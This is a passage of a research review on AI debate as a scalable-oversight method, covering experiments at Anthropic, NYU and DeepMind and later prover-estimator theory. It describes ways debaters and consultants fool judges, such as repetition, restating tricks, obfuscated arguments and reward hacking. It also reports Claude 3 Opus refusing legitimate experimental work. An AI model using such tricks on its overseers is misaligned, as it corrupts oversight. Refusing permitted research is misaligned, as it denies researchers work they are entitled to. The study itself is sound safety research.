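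Human judges were slightly underconfident after debates, while model judges were overconfident. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to 95–98%, depending on the method.

Debates between GPT-4 models at NYU a few months earlier had shown no advantage over consultancy. In the first Anthropic and UCL pilot, debate already beat consultancy using GPT-4 without best-of-N, so optimisation for persuasiveness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Across all the experiments with GPT-4 models, human accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, with different questions each time.

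The evidence that stronger debaters help human judges comes mainly from one further experiment with weaker models. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 or GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo. The two weaker debaters produced very similar results, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. People and models evidently find different things persuasive. The human results therefore support the claim that better models make debates more useful, but provide little direct evidence that selecting harder for persuasiveness does.

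In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The most common causes of error had been similar at NYU.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges only in what they had read. Irving raised the same limit in Quanta Magazine's 2024 article on the work, *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that models trained to be honest may be poor stand-ins for deceptive ones. They expect debate to need evidence that a judge can verify, since a liar could otherwise invent a different story.

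### Is best-of-N a fair substitute for training?

Quanta Magazine also wrongly described the debaters as having been trained to be persuasive. Readers disagreed from the start about how much the lack of training matters. Khan and colleagues concluded that optimising for persuasiveness can make models more truthful, and that this paves the way for training them through debate. When they announced the paper online, one reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters were optimised using the judge's gradients, and thought that a result limited to inference time would generalise much less far. Others replied that best-of-N approximates reinforcement learning well, at least in moderate amounts.

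The case for using best-of-N to approximate reinforcement learning is that both methods favour whatever the judge finds convincing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) offers some mathematical support, citing a proof that, under certain conditions and in the limit, best-of-N is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Best-of-N can also reveal some of the same dangers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger N can make reward hacking worse, because a wider search is more likely to find an output that exploits the scorer's errors. If debate had failed under best-of-N, there would have been good reason to doubt that training would work.

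The argument against best-of-N is that it can only choose among arguments the model already tends to write. Suppose one argument in a thousand uses a trick that fools the judge. A debater choosing among 16 arguments would have the trick available less than 2% of the time. A training run with 50,000 attempts would produce it about 50 times, and each win would make it more common, until the model used it in almost every debate. Something like this happened with the "at first glance" formula in Anthropic's early runs.

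A judge that works well as a selector may work badly as a source of reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every output correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, but can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate scorer. Best-of-N depends only on which argument scores highest, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

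A trend seen with a little optimisation may also not hold with a lot. Suppose an honest argument has a 30% chance of being good enough to convince the judge and a dishonest one has a 10% chance. With eight attempts, the chance of producing at least one convincing argument rises to 94% for the honest debater and 57% for the dishonest one, so the honest debater's lead grows from 20 percentage points to 37. With 32 attempts, the chances are almost 100% and 97%, and the lead nearly vanishes. Real debates are more complicated, but the example shows how an honest debater could gain an advantage from moderate optimisation and lose it with more.

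The evidence from Khan and colleagues suggests that mild pressure to persuade favours the truth when the judge cannot see the source text but can check quotations from it. This made training debaters worth trying, though one of the researchers accepted in the online discussion that training would apply much more pressure. NYU researchers tested such training directly later in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and Arcadia Alignment returned to best-of-N in 2026.

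### Anthropic after 2024

The paper by Khan and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024, but Anthropic published little more on debate. In the discussion of the 2023 update, one of the researchers mentioned plans to turn it into a full paper, but Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed no article on debate up to July 2026. The list isn't a complete record of the company's research, since it omits the paper by Khan and colleagues.

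Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained why. One possible reason is a change of leadership. In 2024, Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead* reported that Leike, formerly of OpenAI, would lead Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers. His team would also work on automating alignment research and on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. By 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* was presenting weak-to-strong supervision as a way to study how to oversee systems smarter than people.

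Cost may also have played a part. In his 2024 talk, Michael said that models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that to compete, debate would probably need as much investment as developers were putting into RLHF. He thought well-resourced organisations were best placed to make that investment. Anthropic was one of them, so cost alone would not explain why it turned to other methods.

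## Google DeepMind and New York University, 2024: model judges and small-scale training

In 2024, two groups ran debates without human participants to study whether debate could work as a training method. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models judge debates on nine sets of questions, but did not train the debaters. Researchers at NYU then trained a small model to win debates before a model judge.

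### What a model judge makes possible

Human verdicts are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues' judges gave roughly one every nine minutes. Kenton and colleagues therefore used models as judges instead of people. They made about five million calls to language models, including those that produced the debaters' arguments.

One cycle of training at NYU used about 10,000 verdicts. Human judges would have needed around 1,500 hours to give that many, at about nine minutes each, and would have had to start again whenever the researchers changed a setting. A model judge can also give a probability for each answer, which a training program can use directly as a reward.

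Model judges also make comparisons easier to control, because a frozen model applies the same standards to every debate. Human judges get better with practice, which complicated NYU's 2023 comparison between debate and consultancy.

Results from model judges may not apply to people. Khan and colleagues had already found two debaters that model judges rated very differently but that helped human judges about equally. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments, and their study can't reduce that uncertainty. When debate fails with a model judge, it is also hard to tell whether the problem is debate itself or a poor judge.

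A different drawback of a good model judge is that it may already know the answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people who couldn't program judged debates about code. It explains that the team didn't use an automated judge because the model would have had to reason like a clever person while ignoring everything it knew about programming. The DeepMind researchers used model judges mainly to speed up their research, and still expected people to judge when developers aligned a real system.

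### DeepMind's nine tasks

Most earlier studies relied on QuALITY, where the judge's only disadvantage is not having read the story. Kenton and colleagues also wanted to test differences in ability, so they turned nine existing datasets into questions with two answers and sampled 128 questions from each.

| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; a version of GPQA in which debaters see an expert's explanation | The text, and sometimes ability |
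| Text questions with nothing hidden | MMLU, on school and college subjects; GSM8KQA, school mathematics with solutions in code; PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles; TruthfulQA; GPQA | Ability only |
| Questions with images, nothing hidden | MMMU, at college level | Nothing, because judge and debaters were the same model |

In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B. Debates lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. For each turn, a debater wrote four arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive.

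Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, which extended the result from QuALITY to new subjects. Because consultancy is a weak baseline, Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge that answers the question alone. This baseline is harder to beat because no other model is arguing for a wrong answer.

### Where debate failed to help

The table shows how each judge did after reading a debate, compared with answering alone and without the hidden text.

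| Judge | Hidden text | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

The middle two rows of the right-hand column, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, matter most for scalable oversight because these judges were weaker than the debaters but still competent. Their results show a small benefit from debate or none. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. A p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence when it is the only favourable result among several comparisons. Quanta Magazine reported that debate always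 led to more accuracy across DeepMind's tasks, which is true only of the comparison with consultancy.

Every judge did best when it could read the text. A weak model did better with the text than when the text was hidden and two strong models argued about it.

Changes to the debate format made little difference. One round worked as well as three. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy or have no effect, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. Giving each debater one attempt per turn instead of four made no substantial difference either. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training, because choosing the best of several attempts (best-of-N) is meant to imitate it. However, the imitation was imperfect because the debater model chose the argument, whereas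 training would favour whatever the judge preferred.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles from PrOntoQA and 12 on questions from TruthfulQA. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of the 12 logic debates, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Half of the 12 TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer.

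The logic debates support the view that poor judging was the main problem. That still counts partly against debate, because the method is meant to reduce a hard question to a step that a limited judge can check. If the honest debater finds the right step and the judge still gets it wrong, either the judge needs training or the debaters need to break the argument down further. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also found, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate improved on consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

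### Letting the model choose its answer

In training, a model would normally defend the answer it thinks is right, so assigning half the debaters a wrong answer imitates training poorly. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at "open" debates and consultancies, where the model under study argues for its own choice. They selected these from existing transcripts, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answers were correct on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

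In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on questions with hidden text, because trusting a model that is right 88% of the time usually leads to the right answer.

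Debate could nevertheless be better for training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, and so gives about 77 correct verdicts. A judge in debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and also gives about 77 correct verdicts. But the consultancy judge gives right and wrong answers the same average reward, 0.9, so training on its verdicts would do nothing to correct the model's mistakes. The debate judge gives right answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.4.

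Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strengths, using opening arguments only. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on questions with hidden text. On the other text questions, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. Every debater had an advantage when arguing for the truth, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's strength, whereas it had in Khan and colleagues' study.

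### Debaters that would not lie well

The abandoned code experiment was designed to have a large gap in ability between the models and the human judges. Five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce. They could search the web and question the models.

In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. GPT-4 Turbo made vague and sometimes absurd arguments for wrong answers. When asked to defend the claim that a program counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world", it appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition". The team then tried harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. It often switched to the right answer on easy questions, and on hard ones the honest side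 made too many mistakes. This time judges were right in nine of ten consultancies and again in eight of ten debates.

The samples are tiny, and *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* does not treat the results as evidence against debate. If a dishonest consultant can rarely fool a layperson, the experiment doesn't resemble the situation that worries researchers. Instructions alone evidently did not produce a capable liar, and the team suggested fine-tuning as a possible remedy.

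### Training a debater at NYU

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen worked with David Rein and Julian Michael to train Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on questions from QuALITY. They first fine-tuned it on transcripts from the earlier NYU and Khan experiments, because small models debate badly without this step. In preliminary work, the team's untrained models had been wordy and vague, and sounded like schoolchildren in a debating club.

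Arnesen and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, while discouraging large changes from the original model. They chose it over standard reinforcement learning because it was easier to set up and tune.

The pairs came from self-play in two-turn debates. For the debater being trained, a program generated two opening speeches and then two follow-ups to each opening, which made four complete debates for the judge to read. An opening's reward was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer across the two debates that began with it. For example, if the judge's confidence was 0.8 and 0.6 in the debates with the first opening, and 0.5 in both debates with the second, the openings' rewards were 0.7 and 0.5.

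Standard DPO would record only that the first opening won. The NYU version also uses the size of the difference, and trains the model towards preferring the first opening with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Here the result is about 80%. If the rewards had been 0.61 and 0.60, it would have been only 52%, so the model learns little from pairs that the judge can barely tell apart. The team ran two cycles, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

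### A judge that doubts its adviser

The reward depended on the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which had three faults. It was overconfident, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, and it was easy to manipulate. In the preliminary work, restating the question and the wrong answer at the start and end of a speech raised its error rate by ten percentage points.

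Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, an approach close to the 2018 plan for a model of human judges. The new judge was more accurate and better calibrated, and the restating trick no longer worked. In preliminary work, training on human verdicts had produced better calibration than training on the correct answers, probably because people also report how confident they are. The judge's training data included no transcripts from the trained debaters, and the judge stayed frozen while they were trained.

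The team also added two new forms of consultancy to find out which part of debate helps the judge. The table gives average accuracy over debaters at different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
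| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side, by consultants who can't see each other's work | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases side by side, by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Seven of those points remain when neither side replies to the other, so most of the benefit comes from letting the judge directly compare a case for each answer. In the team's preliminary single-turn debates, double consultancy did as well as debate.

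### The four-point gain

Training with DPO raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when reading debates between fully trained debaters than between untrained ones (p < 10⁻⁶). Since the judge had not changed, the debaters must have become more informative. Anthropic's 2023 runs had not shown this, because most of the improvement there came from training the judge.

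Training a consultant in the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy, but it did make the consultant more persuasive. The judge believed the consultant 36% of the time at the start of training and about 50% at the end. If the judge's accuracy was 68% throughout, it believed the consultant 54% of the time when the consultant was right and 18% when it was wrong at the start, and 68% and 32% at the end, a rise of 14 percentage points in both cases.

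The transcripts suggest why. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer than untrained consultants, though this trend was barely significant. Almost everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Repetition and confident assertion work equally well for true and false answers, so rewarding them doesn't help a judge find the truth. Such a speech is less convincing when an opponent supplies real evidence.

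Arnesen and colleagues also tested the debaters and consultants with a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Its preferences among debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks suited to the original judge.

The experiment is good evidence that training against an opponent can encourage a debater to reveal useful facts. It is not much of a test of supervision by a weaker judge, because the debater, Llama 3 8B, is far less capable than the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and its only advantage was access to the story. The team also found little sign that rebuttals influenced the verdicts, although the 2018 proposal relied on debaters exposing each other's errors. Stronger debaters might still learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. Like other studies that assign debaters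 their answers, this one couldn't measure answer accuracy.

### Plans for training

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) set out DeepMind's plans in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the company's safety research posted in August on the Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site. They said more bluntly than the paper had that debate was significantly worse than giving the judge all the information, although theory suggested it should be nearly as good. When no information was hidden, weak judges did no better with debates than without them. They said that for debate to succeed in the long run, stronger debaters must make judges much more accurate, but evidence of this was still limited.

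Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were bad at judging them. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that this was because developers train and select models to answer questions directly, which makes judging a debate unfamiliar. The team was therefore trying to train judges that imitated people better, and then planned to fine-tune the debaters through debate and check whether the gaps closed.

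NYU gave a different reason for training. Earlier studies had tested the basic premises of debate, and the team wanted to see how models would adapt to the goal of winning and whether debate would still work under that pressure. In his late-2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael raised a further problem for training on real questions. Both debaters may be defending wrong answers, and it isn't clear how a judge should choose between them in a way that pushes the model towards the truth. The QuALITY experiments avoid this because one of the two answers is always right.

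DeepMind's mixed results probably affected how it pursued training more than whether it pursued it. Kenton and colleagues had already described training as a major reason for studying debate, and one of the team said soon after publication that it would come next. He described the inference-time study as a cheap way to avoid spending much more on fine-tuning with a bad set-up. Anthropic had followed the same order in 2023, trying best-of-N before reinforcement learning. At NYU, training was apparently under way before DeepMind published, and followed the encouraging results from Khan and colleagues. The disappointing results did change DeepMind's next step, which became improving the judge.

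Good results from the inference-time experiments would have encouraged the move to training, and DeepMind treated poor ones as a problem that training might fix. This is defensible on principle, because the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have already learned to play well, and prompted models haven't. But for the same reason, the experiments could never have counted heavily against debate as a training method. A direct test had to wait until DeepMind trained debaters itself, in work it published in 2026.

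## Theory at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

The 2018 argument for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Trained debaters have limited and roughly equal computing power, and nobody had shown that the honest debater wins under those conditions. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes found at OpenAI suggested that the honest debater sometimes doesn't win.

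Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked on this gap at Google DeepMind. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving compared the rules of a debate to the cryptographic protocols that secure computer systems. They wanted rules that provably work under clearly stated assumptions and still match how real systems behave.

### Checking a single step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues required that the honest debater need little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and that the number of questions put to people stay fixed however long the problem is. They put no limit on the dishonest debater's computing power.

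The theory models a task as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. The main example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and people have to judge what counts as clear. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how. A real person answers when the judge consults the oracle, whereas a debater consults it by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time.

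Suppose the review takes 10,000 steps, each simple enough for a person to check. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes out all 10,000 steps and the final answer.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, perhaps step 6,204, where the proposer left out a study because it had no control group.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it relies on, and puts at most one question to a person, such as whether this is a clear flaw.
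4. The proposer wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find it by doing the review itself and comparing the steps. If every step is right, a dishonest critic has no real error to cite. For a task of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so a review of 100,000 steps would take about 12.5 times as much work as one of 10,000. The judge would still need only one human answer, whereas checking the longer review without a debate could take up to 100,000.

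This version lets both the judge and the debaters use cross-examination, so the judge can skip most of the transcript. The result also covers tasks where the proposer has to devise its own plan. In these tasks, the proposer writes out the plan and a justification, and the critic can challenge a step in either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected developers to keep running the debate without people after training, and to trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objected. By 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton planned to keep only the proposer's first answer.

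### When people disagree

People sometimes disagree on whether a flaw is clear. The 2023 paper also covers an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The proposer has to state a probability, for example that 75% of people would call the flaw clear. If the critic disputes the figure, the judge polls people to check whether it is about right.

If the critic doesn't dispute the stated probability, the debaters draw an answer with that probability and move on. To prevent either debater from controlling the draw, each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. Suppose the stated probability that the flaw is clear is 0.75, and the debaters name 0.9 and 0.3. The result is 0.2, which is below 0.75, so the answer is that the flaw is clear. The result is random as long as one debater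 chose at random. This solves the problem of random noise that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018.

Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem uses a number *K* to measure how sensitive the final answer is to them. If every human probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. *K* is small when the final answer is an average of a thousand people's answers, but extremely large when it depends on whether an odd number of them said yes, because a single mistake reverses the result.

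Under the theorem, the number of human answers grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. But with the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs roughly 20 million answers even when *K* is 1, because it has to check the proposer's probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would have to accept much rougher checks.

### Why a black box calls for two debaters

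The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted system, without a critic, can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate reached in 2018. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x × y, and then tests the resulting formula at randomly chosen numbers. This works if the judge knows the whole formula, but it does not carry over to human judgements. A person can say only that a study is flawed (1) or not flawed (0), and cannot sensibly say what would follow if the value were 5.

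Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the theorem is false when part of the problem is a black box. Debate still works in that case because one debater makes the "there is" choices, the other makes the "for every" choices, and the judge asks only ordinary questions.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same black box. Irving co-wrote a post in June 2025 on why results about debate need this property. As a rule of thumb, a proof that doesn't relativise is unlikely to help with AI safety, because the judges are people, whom researchers can question but can't rewrite as equations. The rule may not apply where a stronger judge is available, such as a computer program whose code is known.

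The same pattern appears in the larger class NEXP. If the whole problem can be turned into arithmetic, two systems that can't communicate are enough, even if they are on the same side. If part of the problem is a black box, the systems must compete and be able to cross-examine each other. But relativising is only a minimum requirement. It accounts for the limits of human judgement but not for the limits of the debaters' knowledge, which cause obfuscated arguments.

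### When the full argument is too long

The 2023 theorem requires an argument that a person could check line by line, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why such an argument may be too long for the proposer to write out. A model may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in 1,000 steps that no person can judge. If each step takes another 1,000 to explain in human terms, the full argument has a million steps.

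Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore added a second oracle to represent what the debaters know and people don't. This suggests a way to shorten the proposer's argument. The proposer writes 1,000 steps in its own terms, the critic picks one, and the proposer explains only that one in 1,000 smaller steps that people can understand. The critic then picks one of the smaller steps for the judge to check. The proposer writes 2,000 steps in total, instead of the million it would need to explain every step in human terms.

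Obfuscated arguments become a problem again when the proposer stops writing everything out. If neither debater can tell which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the critic would have to check them all, without reducing the work. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the critic set similar problems to which it secretly knew the answers, to test whether the proposer could solve them. This worked in some of their examples but not in others.

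### Prover-estimator debate

By 2025, Irving had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In June that year he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In its protocol, the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of an argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, then tries to show that these probabilities are wrong.

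1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the claim under debate. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
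4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply about the original claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If the prover got the direction wrong, it loses by the same rule.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict.

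Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes also rise from round to round.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, the critic would have to guess, and the prover would win nine times out of ten. Here the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These figures are consistent because one false subclaim is enough to make the main claim false.

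The prover can choose any subclaim and say that the estimator's 90% is too low. The judge finds the subclaim true nine times out of ten, which gains the prover 0.1, and false one time in ten, which loses it 0.9. A dishonest prover's average gain is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. A reviewer may be unable to point to a bug but can reasonably assume the program has some. The programmer must then provide evidence, such as tests, that the code works.

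### The theorem and its conditions

One half of the guarantee is completeness, which means that an honest prover can win. If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable (a condition explained below), it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. Here *d* is the number of times the argument splits and ρ measures how delicate the argument is.

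Soundness means that lying doesn't pay. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward below

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An estimator can hold a prover that is right on only 80% of questions to about 0.0031 plus the margin. The difference is small but rewards accuracy.

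Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these two halves to derive a result about training. At equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a chosen tolerance, so a tolerance of 1% gives more than 95% accuracy. The result requires that the prover knows the answer and that its argument is stable on all but at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With the same ρ and *d* and a 1% tolerance, that allows exceptions on at most one question in 25,600, which would be very hard to confirm for real tasks.

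The equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

The proof of soundness constructs the estimator by starting with uninformative probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover could detect a systematic error. Only a limited number of corrections are needed, so the finished estimator is fairly small, although the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not whether training can find one.

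The main theorem published in June 2025 contained an error. The theorem defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. They became co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026. This report describes the protocol and theorem from that revision.

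### Stable and unstable arguments

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A low ρ means the conclusion can still be right when a few scattered subclaims are wrong.

| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies favour a drug, and 66 do | 17 | About 4 |
| Most of 99 studies favour a drug, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
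| Ten subclaims are all true | 1 | 10 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 favourable studies must be wrong for the majority to be overturned every time. If the errors fall at random among those 66, each has a 26% chance of being wrong, or about 1 in 4.

An honest prover needs stability because a dishonest estimator can behave like the honest one in the earlier example. Suppose all ten subclaims are true this time, and the estimator again gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%. Its error is 100 percentage points on the main claim but only ten on each subclaim. If every subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator needs an error of only one point in the next round and a tenth of a point in the round after that. The stakes rise each round so that a small error at the end is meant to be penalised more than a large lie at the start. This works only if the errors can't shrink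 faster than the stakes grow, which stability guarantees.

The protocol therefore rejects sound but delicate arguments along with obfuscated ones. A liar no longer benefits from obfuscation, but an honest prover can't win without a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, makes the same assumption and accepts that an unstable question will go unanswered.

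How restrictive this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. Questions in empirical science and law might often meet this condition. Mathematical proofs usually won't, because every step has to hold, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to proof-checking software. Someone also has to confirm that the evidence is independent, since ten studies that share one faulty dataset may all be wrong.

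### Objections to the protocol

Beth Barnes admired the technical work but thought the paper's title was "a bit misleading". Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she argued that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because researchers could already have kept liars from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look the same. She also noted that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. The 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

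Barnes would prefer a protocol that could show whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Debaters who understand the relevant mathematics can quickly recognise a false lemma in a long proof, so the proof deserves some trust even though every step matters. They cannot do this when the argument is a long list of claims that a number has no factors in particular ranges.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, asked whether her doubts were about the proof's estimator, which might exist without being practically useful. He also proposed a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in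 that case.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that the estimator could also be shown the prover's reasoning. The guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator or a very different model, so the theorem does not support using a weak, trusted model to oppose a stronger one.

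Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as thinking unpleasant claims improbable. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could steer the debate towards the bias. The estimator would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict itself, and would lose either way. Irving accepted that the problem was serious. He described debate as a fast way to reach the result of a much longer process in which people check everything. If their biases would corrupt that process, debate can reproduce the error. He was particularly concerned about AI systems doing safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

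### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

The 2025 work left open whether stability was necessary. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen addressed this in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the proposer splits a claim and says which subclaims are true. If the split is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit, the critic can point this out and win immediately. Otherwise, the critic chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

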